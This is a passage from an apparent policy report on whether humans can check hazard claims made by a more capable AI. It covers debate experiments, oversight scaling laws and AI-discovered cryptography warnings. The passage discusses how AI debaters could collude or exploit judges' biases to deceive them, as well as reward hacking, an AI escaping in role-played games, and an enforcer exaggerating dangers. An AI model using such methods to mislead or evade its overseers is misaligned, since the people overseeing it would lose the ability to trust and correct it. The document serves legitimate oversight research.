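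It would be difficult to test directly whether people can judge the danger claims of a far better-informed AI. To count the false claims a committee accepts, the experimenter has to know which claims are false, which rules out claims that no human can evaluate. Researchers can instead study people who have less information or skill than the experimenter, and see how well they judge a stronger adviser.

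## Experiments on weaker judges checking stronger AI

Most research on judging a stronger adviser uses debate. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI, picks the winner. A listing body could use debate by having a second AI argue against each of the enforcer's hazard claims. The body would then hear objections it couldn't have found itself, but it would still have to decide whether they were sound.

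### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AIs see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which AI gave more true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

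A mathematical result gives some reason to believe this. In one of its examples, a debater claims there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent points to that half. She then has to split that half, and so on. After about 20 steps they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. For all numbers of up to 100 digits, the argument would take a little over 330 steps, although nobody could count those primes one by one.

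Irving and colleagues show that the same approach works for every problem in a class called PSPACE. These are problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though it may take an astronomically long time. A judge who can do only quick checks could therefore settle questions far beyond his ability. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that, in theory, the judge needs to read only a tiny part of the debate's record.

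The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never gets the last step wrong. It also assumes that the judge can inspect whatever the argument finally depends on. Irving and colleagues point out that two AIs can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. An enforcer that kept its evidence secret would put the listing body in the same position as that judge.

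### A hazard claim that comes down to one test

Here is how a debate about a new refrigerant might go:

1. The enforcer claims that the gas would destroy most of the ozone layer within 30 years.
2. Its opponent replies that the gas would never get that high, because sunlight breaks it down within days.
3. The enforcer answers that it lasts for decades, and that the laboratory which saw it break down used a lamp much harsher than sunlight.
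4. The opponent says that half of any sample disappears after nine days outdoors.

The listing body can settle this without understanding atmospheric chemistry. A technician can seal some of the gas in a quartz flask, which lets ultraviolet light through, leave the flask on a roof for nine days and measure how much gas remains. If half has gone, the enforcer loses. It can't then argue that some of the gas would still reach the ozone layer, because a debater who switches arguments in this game concedes.

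The test settles the claim only if the opponent chose the right point to attack. If the gas lasted for decades but was harmless to ozone, an opponent who argued about sunlight would lose, and the body would ban a safe refrigerant. For other disputes, such as whether terrorists will misuse a technique, there may be nothing the body can measure to settle them.

### Judges who lack the text

In the first large tests, debaters had information that the judge didn't. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo argued for different answers over three rounds. They could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. For comparison, some judges heard from a single adviser, which argued for the right answer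 half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In a debate one side is always right, so people who judged correctly 88 per cent of the time accepted the true side in 88 per cent of cases and the false side in 12 per cent. Their discrimination, the gap between those two rates, was 76 points, compared with 56 for people with one adviser.

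People with one adviser usually got the answer wrong because they couldn't get the key evidence out of an adviser who was hiding it, while people judging debates usually did so because the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. That suggests better debaters would help. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, an earlier study of the same kind of task from 2023, also suggests this. Its judges were right 84 per cent of the time when skilled humans debated, against 74 per cent with one human adviser. With the AI debaters of the time, which quoted less and repeated themselves, debate was no better than a single adviser (78 against 80 per cent).

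Hiding the story from the judges is an easy test of debate, though, because they could have answered the questions if they had been given the text, and the quotations gave them parts of it. A listing body might not understand the enforcer's files even if it had all of them.

### Judges who lack the ability

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues separated gaps in information from gaps in ability. They used nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and mostly weaker AI models as the judges. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was less able.

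Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every type of question. When the article was hidden from them, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than alone, though judges did better still when they could read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate helped little or not at all compared with answering alone. Of the two most relevant judges, one improved slightly, and the other's improvement could have been chance.

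When a single AI adviser argued for the answer it had picked as correct, judges followed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When a second AI argued the other side, the judges became much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

Newer models have done better when nothing is hidden from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed. In three of five pairings of models, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over hearing only from the proposer. For instance, debate helped Claude Opus 4.5 judge Opus 4.6, which could solve about twice as many of the puzzles. In those three pairings, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right ones about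 as often as they did without debate.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did much less of their own checking after a critic responded, and they summarised its disagreement as if it were testimony. This resembles automation bias, except that the judges relied on the critic as well as the proposer.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. So a listing body might need only one good critique that its staff then check, rather than a long debate. But the critic was always as capable as the proposer, so the experiment doesn't show how much a critic would help if it were weaker than the enforcer.

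### People judging scientific claims

Two studies have tested people on claims more like those a listing body would hear. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about subjects such as masks before and after hearing from one AI adviser or two opposing ones. Half the participants were sceptical of the scientific consensus on COVID-19.

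With one adviser, people accepted its position 84 per cent of the time when it was right and 63 per cent of the time when it was wrong, a gap of 21 points. About half of the people who started with the right answer changed their minds when the adviser was wrong. Debate widened the gap to 40 points, and the sceptics gained as much accuracy from it as everyone else.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten unfamiliar subjects, including mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). About half the judges started with a false belief about the subject. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which is no longer among the strongest models.

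| Study | Right before any advice | After one adviser | After a debate | Discrimination after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63% | 60% | 70% | 40 points |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% | 49% | 58% | 15 points |

(The first column is for people who then saw a debate. Those who had one adviser started at 61 and 51 per cent.)

The second result is less impressive than the paper's title suggests. The improvement from 41 to 58 per cent was statistically significant, but the starting score was below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The final score is consistent with 53 right answers from 92 people, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in eleven. The debaters also had no verified quotations, so a judge who knew nothing about mirror life mostly had to decide which AI sounded right.

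Combining several people's votes after a debate worked better, with groups reaching 62 to 65 per cent accuracy. Letting people discuss the debate before their final answer did not help. Judgments made with at least 85 per cent confidence were more accurate, with about three-quarters correct, but they made up only 28 per cent of the total.

Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. A listing body that planned to use a trusted but weaker AI as the judge would need to test that model first.

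### What happens as the gap grows

The judges and advisers in these studies are much closer in ability than people and a superintelligent enforcer would be. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how oversight changes as the ability gap widens. They had AI models of different strengths play four games, with one side as the overseer, and measured general ability with Elo ratings like those in chess. A player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games in eleven.

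They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability when the overseer could use intermediate models, each checking a slightly stronger one.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a harmful change to a program | 10.0% |
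| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7 per cent is far higher than the others, but a judge who picks a side at random succeeds half the time, so the rate means a discrimination of about three points. Random players almost never win the other games, so the low success rates in those games may reflect more skill. All four rates come from lines fitted to the results of 2025-era or older models playing what Engels and colleagues call relatively simple games, so they are a poor guide to exact rates for hazard claims.

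More encouragingly, in most of the debate tests, more capable judges were more accurate, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. If that pattern held, a listing body would gain by improving its judges even though it could never catch up with the enforcer. Nobody knows whether it would hold for debaters far beyond human ability.

### Arguments too long to check

Debate can fail even with an honest and capable opponent. In the obfuscated-arguments problem, a dishonest debater might divide a claim into a thousand steps, only one of them false, so that neither side can work out which. An opponent who has to name the false step will probably pick a true one and lose.

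*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes different rules. The opponent estimates how likely each step is to be true, and the first debater has to show that one of the estimates is wrong. This lets the opponent cast doubt on a claim without finding the mistake. An opponent who knows only that about one step in a thousand is false can call each step 99.9 per cent likely. If the claim needs all thousand steps and they are independent, those estimates make it only about 37 per cent likely to be true (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The proposal is mathematical, and a real opponent would need good estimates for steps it doesn't understand.

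Another approach is to have the advisers cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AIs work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3 per cent on average but worsened stronger judges' results by about 3 per cent. A listing body would be a weak judge, so the method might suit it. However, two advisers trying to agree may agree on something false.

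### Objections to relying on debate

Critics doubt that the truth is easier to defend, because a false claim can be simple and familiar while the correct reply may take ten minutes to explain. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive overall. When judges heard from only one adviser, a more persuasive adviser made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues also found an advantage for the truth, but it didn't clearly grow with the debaters' skill on questions where no text was hidden from the judge.

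Developers had trained all these models to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending falsehoods. It's unclear how much of the truth's advantage would remain with an enforcer that was good at lying. Training models to win debates might remove that advantage or strengthen it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) offers some evidence that training strengthens it, because debate training reduced reward hacking, which here means winning the judge's approval without being right. But Carro and colleagues cite another training study in which debaters also learned to exploit their judge.

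Both debaters may also share a mistake, especially if they are copies of the same model. *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best AI judges made mostly the same errors, so the best panel of three was only 0.06 points more accurate than the best single judge. If an opponent missed the same flaws as the enforcer in half of the enforcer's false claims, a body that would otherwise catch 88 per cent of those claims might catch only 44 per cent.

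It would be worse if the debaters shared an interest. Two AIs that both wanted more bans could stage a debate that the enforcer always won, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge. The usual reply, that each debater has a reason to expose the other because they can't both win, holds only if they care more about winning than about what happens afterwards. An opponent from a different developer, with no role in enforcement, would be safer than a second copy of the enforcer.

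Finally, judges may reward style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people AI debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In some versions, one side's arguments were altered, for example to be longer, use more jargon or contain fallacies. These changes moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only versions that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary bad style may matter less. But an AI that had practised on human judges might find changes that sway them more.

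Judges can partly protect themselves by relying on evidence instead of prose. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges were more accurate when they saw only verified quotations than when they also saw the debaters' arguments. But clear arguments don't help a judge who can't follow them. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic debates that their best AI judge got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge had made its own logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw. A listing body could use a proof-checking program to check such logical steps.

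### How much a verdict should count

In these experiments true and false answers were equally common, but a reasonably honest enforcer's claims would mostly be true. A verdict against the enforcer would therefore be much weaker evidence than the judges' accuracy suggests. If a body as accurate as Khan's human judges reviewed 1,000 hazard claims, 50 of them false, it would catch 44 of the false claims but also reject 114 true ones, so 72 per cent of the claims it rejected would be true. With the accuracy people achieved on COVID-19 claims, the figure would be 89 per cent.

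A claim that survived a debate before the more accurate body would be over 99 per cent likely to be true, up from 95 per cent. A listing body could therefore reasonably use debate to approve claims and to decide which ones need more testing, but it shouldn't drop a ban just because the enforcer lost a debate. In the refrigerant case, if the enforcer lost, the next step would be to send a technician up to the roof.

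## Two AI-found cryptography warnings in late 2026

In late 2026, people had to judge two real warnings based on AI discoveries. On 30 November, Anthropic published an attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards, with proofs that anyone could check. On 2 December, the US government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption already in use, but it published no evidence.

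### The cryptography involved

When a browser connects to a bank's website, they agree on a secret key over a line that anyone might be tapping, and the bank proves its identity with a digital signature. Both steps rely on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. RSA, an older system, relies on the difficulty of recovering two huge prime numbers from their product. Newer systems use points on an elliptic curve. A computer starts at a known point and jumps along the curve a secret number of times. Someone who sees only the start and finish can't feasibly work out how many jumps it made.

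A large enough quantum computer could undo both calculations, though nobody has built one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore adopted "post-quantum" replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. These hide secrets in lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. NIST chose "structured" lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes them more efficient, but an attacker might exploit the same pattern.

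### A faster attack at sizes nobody uses

Anthropic's unreleased Claude models found a way for a quantum computer to exploit it. Lean can check the proofs, so nobody had to trust Claude or Anthropic that the algorithm worked.

The attack's speed depends on *n*, the size of each structured block in the lattice. Earlier attacks become exponentially slower as *n* grows. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of outside cryptographers, the new attack takes about *n*^O(log *n*) steps when the number of blocks is fixed, which grows far more slowly. Suppose, with invented constants, that the old attack takes 2^(*n*/2) steps and the new one takes 2^(20(log₂ *n*)²):

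| Block size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,280 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^2,000 |
| 8,192 | 2^4,096 | 2^3,380 |
| 65,536 | 2^32,768 | 2^5,120 |

The new attack is much better for very large blocks and much worse for small ones. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by adding blocks, so they stay in the top row. The theorem is true and a real advance, but someone who knew only the theorem could easily conclude that the standards were broken.

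### Two weeks of review

Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). Rumours spread before the papers came out. On 28 November the Guardian reported that AI companies were holding back findings that might upend the security of the internet. The next day, news broke that 21 cryptographers from universities and industry had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) noted that no public evidence confirmed a practical break. The group is not part of Anthropic, as Kanchwala's headline *'Not An Anthropic Group'* states, but Anthropic chose which results to send it.

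CIRG published its assessment on 30 November, the same day as the papers. It found that the new attack would need vastly more computation to break ML-KEM or ML-DSA than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach, and it called the scale "galactic". Even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions. NIST designed the smallest version of ML-KEM to be about as hard to break as a cipher with a 128-bit key, which has 2^128 possible keys, a number with 39 digits.

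The reviewers say in a footnote that they used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate its cost. So even leading specialists, with two weeks and only a few papers to read, relied partly on AI for the most important number in their statement. They didn't name the models. If they used Claude, their second opinion relied partly on a model closely related to the system that found the attack.

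An arithmetic mistake by the models would hardly matter here, because the attack would still be hopeless even if the estimate were a trillion trillion times too high. Missing a much faster version of the attack would be more serious. CIRG said in its statement that it expects someone to improve the attack in the near future and doesn't know whether the improvements will threaten the standards.

Anthropic also told the reviewers that it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the special structure. Three of its four papers strengthened the case for those unstructured lattices. CIRG counted all this as meaningful evidence that mainstream unstructured systems are secure. But how much a failed search shows depends on the effort behind it, and Lean can't check how hard Anthropic looked. CIRG therefore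 asked AI companies to report what they try, which systems they fail to break and how much effort they spend on each. A listing body would need the same information from an enforcer.

CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It also advised users to:

- choose the highest security level that each application can support
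- combine systems based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both
- build software in which one encryption method can quickly replace another.

It urged NIST to standardise a wider variety of systems, including less efficient ones. NIST had already chosen HQC, a backup that doesn't use lattices.

### Different readings of the same theorem

Anthropic, whose view was close to the reviewers', said the results had no practical consequences for today's security but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). In a statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also saw no threat and told organisations to keep to their existing timetables (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum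 cryptography, says NCSC*).

In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026), of the security firm Trail of Bits, advised people already using the standards to do nothing for now, because they were more likely to expose data by rushing to change keys and making a mistake than by waiting. Ryan still wanted experts to reassess how strong the keys are.

All of them accepted that the standards still stood, and they differed mainly in how much they worried about the future. The future risk depends on what mathematicians and AI models discover next, which no existing proof can settle. NIST has a reason to defend the standards because it chose them, and Anthropic gains some prestige if its model's discovery seems important, but neither claimed much more than CIRG found.

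Anthropic's claim was true and fairly modest, so the review did not test whether CIRG could catch a false one. But CIRG's main reasons for calm, the public block size and its own estimate of the cost, would have worked just as well against a company that exaggerated by claiming to have broken ML-KEM.

### A warning without evidence

The second warning came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own secrets. On 2 December it told the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not name them. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

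*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) lists the eight companies that endorsed the advice: Apple, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Cloudflare, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing and that it was "a big deal", but he couldn't yet give all the details.

At first, outsiders couldn't tell which discovery the officials meant. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the advisory as following Anthropic's lattice papers. That would have made the advice strange, since the NSA was telling people to adopt the standards that the papers had cast some doubt on.

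On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the warning concerned other algorithms, and that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. He said that there was no immediate threat and that he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

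Whitehouse's confirmation may not be an independent second opinion, because the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. His word adds a good deal if British experts checked the mathematics themselves, but almost nothing if they only repeated what the NSA told them, like the agreement of Goldman's devoted follower. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reported that the British prime minister's office also endorsed the NSA's assessment, but the office presumably didn't check the mathematics.

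On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and they don't affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

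Two companies finding weaknesses separately is better evidence than one company finding them, especially if both found the same weakness. The companies didn't say whether they had. They said they would finish replacing their own vulnerable systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. The expense is some evidence that they didn't make up the danger, although they would have had to replace the systems eventually because of quantum computers.

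### What outsiders could work out

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library of the Go programming language, tried to identify the weakness from the NSA's wording. The NSA told organisations to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, which meant looking for the 256-bit curves that protect much of the internet, such as P-256. But it accepted P-384 and RSA with a 3,072-bit key as temporary alternatives. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also thought the attack ran on ordinary computers, because the NSA hadn't mentioned any great progress in building quantum ones.

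Valsorda reasoned carefully, but some of his evidence was weak. According to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi pointed out that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved list a decade earlier, so the NSA would have left it off whether or not an AI had weakened it. Valsorda had other clues, such as the NSA's sudden tolerance of a mixed old-and-new system it had discouraged, but this change is better evidence of urgency than of which system is weak.

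Other hints conflicted. Prince told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was broken, though he added that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people do. Experts told Geller (2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*) that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That fairly described the public evidence, but the officials were withholding the evidence that mattered.

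By 5 December there was a more precise rumour that a new algorithm had cut the security of an *N*-bit elliptic curve from *N*/2 bits to *N*/3 bits (Cook, 2026, *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*). A 256-bit curve would fall from 128 bits of security to about 85. Because each bit doubles the work of an attack, breaking the curve would take nearly nine trillion times less work. Cook estimated that breaking one key would still cost about $100 million in energy, with a plausible range from $10 million to $1 billion. A 384-bit curve would still have 128 bits of security.

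The rumour fits Valsorda's conclusion and the official assurances. A government might pay $100 million to read a rival's secrets, but a thief wouldn't pay that much to empty an ordinary bank account. However, the people spreading the rumour had presumably read Valsorda and the assurances, so the fit is poor evidence that the rumour is true.

### Who could check the claim

| Who | What they had | Could they check the discovery? |
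|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own methods and results | Yes |
| The NSA | The companies' private disclosures | Presumably |
| Britain's NCSC | Information from its American partner | Unclear |
| Cloudflare | A confidential briefing | Unclear |
| Valsorda and other outside specialists | Public statements and rumours | No |
| Most businesses and the public | Official assurances | No |

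Many people in the lower rows were as competent as those above them. Valsorda could probably have judged a paper on elliptic curves in an afternoon, or found someone who could. He had to guess because the people with the evidence wouldn't show it to him. In the rubber-stamp argument, a body is usually helpless because its adviser is more intelligent, but here secrecy was enough to keep people from judging the claims.

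Most organisations that followed the advice would have done so whether or not the claim was true, which was reasonable because they needed to replace the old systems anyway. If the claim was false, they would have lost some time and money by acting early. The risk wasn't trivial, because a rushed upgrade could take important systems offline, as the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) warned in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. But a listing body that banned a useful technology on an unsupported claim could lose far more, and it wouldn't already have been planning the ban.

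Soghoian also noted that NIST, which sets the civilian standards, named no affected algorithms and seemed to express confidence only about the lattice results. This left the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, as the most useful official source of technical information. As he understood it, the people who knew the details had sworn secrecy and risked losing access if they spoke.

The NSA may also be gaining control over who can look for further weaknesses. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on 6 December that the agency had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at any findings. If the report is right, the NSA, the main official source of the warning, can now stop some of the researchers best placed to test it, a power that an AI enforcer would also have.

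Anthropic and OpenAI defended such research in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing it won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. But both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The safeguards are sensible if the discoveries are as serious as the companies say, but fewer outsiders will be able to reproduce those discoveries with the companies' best tools as a result.

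### Evidence too dangerous to publish

Anthropic could publish the lattice attack because nobody can use it. An attack on encryption in use would help thieves and spies until everyone had replaced the weak systems, so the companies had a good reason to keep it secret. The AI-found hazards that outsiders can examine will therefore tend to be the harmless ones, and CIRG's success with the lattice papers is weak evidence about how well people would review a dangerous one.

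The episode is weak evidence about an enforcer for other reasons too. The claims came from companies and governments, which have to worry about rivals, critics and courts. The reviewers were leading specialists in a field with decades of published work, and the theorem, though new, was about mathematics they already understood. An enforcer might report a danger in a science that no human had studied. The evidence is also from a single episode, only days old, and nobody outside a small group knows whether the second warning was accurate.

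The cipher test, in which the claimant breaks a code without explaining how, could work here. Suppose the rumour is true, and outsiders create a key on a 192-bit elliptic curve. The best published methods would take about 2^96 steps to break it, far more than anyone has managed in public. The new method would take about 2^64, which a company with large data centres could carry out. If the company announced the secret number, anyone could check it in a fraction of a second by making the jumps along the curve. The test wouldn't work for a theoretical attack that needs too much computation to run even on a small curve.

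A successful demonstration would show that a shortcut exists, and solving keys of several sizes would give some idea of how powerful it is. Foreign codebreakers would also learn that the shortcut is worth looking for, though they had already learned nearly as much from the announcements. It would still take people who know how organisations use encryption to find out which banks and power stations depend on the weak curves, just as it took specialists to see that the lattice theorem left ML-KEM intact.

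Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk publicly. They could say whether the weakness was real and how urgent it was without publishing the method. But they would have to see the companies' own files. Otherwise they would be like the surveillance court's judges, who approved applications without knowing what the FBI had left out.

Secrecy about weaknesses in encryption can be temporary. Once people have replaced the weak systems and the old messages no longer matter, the companies can publish their methods, and everyone will find out whether the warnings were accurate. Instructions for Bostrom's imaginary bomb made of glass, metal and a battery would never become safe to publish, so a body that banned research on it might never learn whether its adviser had told the truth.

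## Ways to keep human judgement independent, and how they have been tested

Cryptographers who wanted to check the encryption warning lacked the evidence, while the analysts in the farm trial had all of it and still mostly followed their adviser. A listing body could fail in either way. Some proposals for protecting its judgement are meant to make members use what they already know, and others bring in knowledge from sources other than the enforcer. A few are designed for members who know very little, and change the rules so that their ignorance does less damage.

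### Judging before hearing the advice

Members could write down their own view of a hazard claim before they see the enforcer's. A clerk would give them the test results without the enforcer's recommendation, and each would record how likely the technology was to be dangerous enough to list. Mitchell and colleagues favour this partly because auditors can compare the written record with the final decision. The method is a response to the objection that the body can't tell true hazard claims from false ones, but it helps only if members have that ability and aren't using it. If the enforcer chose what the clerk gives members, it can also mislead them before they see its recommendation.

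Buçinca and colleagues tested a version of this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three times out of four. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. Psychologists call these measures cognitive forcing functions.

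| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

These averages imply that people accepted about 72 per cent of the correct suggestions when they saw them immediately, and about 67 per cent with forcing. Discrimination therefore improved from roughly 8 points to 19, but overall accuracy barely changed because people also rejected more correct suggestions. The three kinds of forcing didn't differ significantly, so we can't tell from this experiment whether answering first is any better than waiting half a minute.

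People also vary a lot in how firmly they keep to a first answer. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), participants chose a pension portfolio and then saw an AI's recommendation. Afterwards, 81 per cent revised their choice, nearly always towards the recommendation, but the typical reviser made only about half the suggested change. The social-media researchers in *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026) changed only about 16 per cent of their labels after seeing an AI's, and their final labels differed from the AI's about half the time. But analysts in the farm trial who had already taken a position switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed, perhaps because the agent argued with them.

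So members' first answers won't protect them much if members can quietly abandon those answers. The body could instead treat the changes as a warning sign. If seven of nine members privately doubted a claim and all nine then voted for it, someone should find out what changed their minds, and perhaps repeat the main test.

Changing how the advice is presented looks less promising. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the presentation changed how often people followed an AI but not how well they distinguished its good advice from its bad. They overrode it in 30.5 per cent of trials, and about two-thirds of the advice they overrode was correct. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often found the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome. A listing body that controlled its own procedures might well abolish them.

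### Making members answer for their decisions

Members might check claims more carefully if they had to defend their decisions afterwards. Skitka and colleagues tested this in another flight-simulator experiment, and the result depended on what people had to answer for. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in hiring, reports that their participants showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A listing body that answers mainly for the size of its backlog might not get this benefit.

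Professional pilots were harder to influence. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some of them that they would be accountable, it had no significant effect on their performance. However, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This doesn't show that the feeling caused the checking, because conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

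Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation. In the larger body of research on people dealing with other people, accountability usually helped most when people knew before deciding that they would have to explain themselves, but not to whom. A listing body could copy this by drawing its examiners by lot after each vote.

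Members shouldn't have to answer for outcomes, though. A missed hazard can destroy a city, while a mistaken ban usually goes unnoticed, so someone judged on results would be safest accepting every danger claim. It would be better to ask a member which checks she requested and why she thought they were enough. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do it, which creates an illusion of control. Accountability also won't help a member judge evidence she can't understand.

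### Science courts and special advocates

In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a more elaborate kind of opposition, later known as the science court. Advocates for each side of a technical dispute would present evidence and cross-examine each other. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the answer. They would publish their findings of fact and leave policy decisions to politicians.

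In a listing body, one side would defend the enforcer's claim and the other would bring its own witnesses and tests. This addresses two problems, that the body depends on the enforcer for evidence and that it can't judge that evidence itself. Zheng and colleagues point out that a critic may find a problem without having the authority to stop the work, so the opposing side should at least be able to make the body order a repeat test.

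In 1976, a task force advising President Ford recommended trying a science court, which would rule only on facts, but the idea was never properly tested. Minnesota came close soon afterwards, when its governor offered a science court to farmers who feared that a high-voltage power line would harm their health. The two sides couldn't agree on terms, partly because the farmers also wanted to argue about whether the line was needed. A science court would face the same problem with a hazard claim if the people affected cared more about what they would lose under a ban than about whether the claim was true.

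Open hearings are also useless for a claim that is too dangerous to discuss in public. Since 1997, British courts have handled secret evidence with special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who represent someone the court has excluded from part of the hearing. The advocate reads the secret evidence and argues against it, but after reading it usually can't discuss the case with the excluded person without permission.

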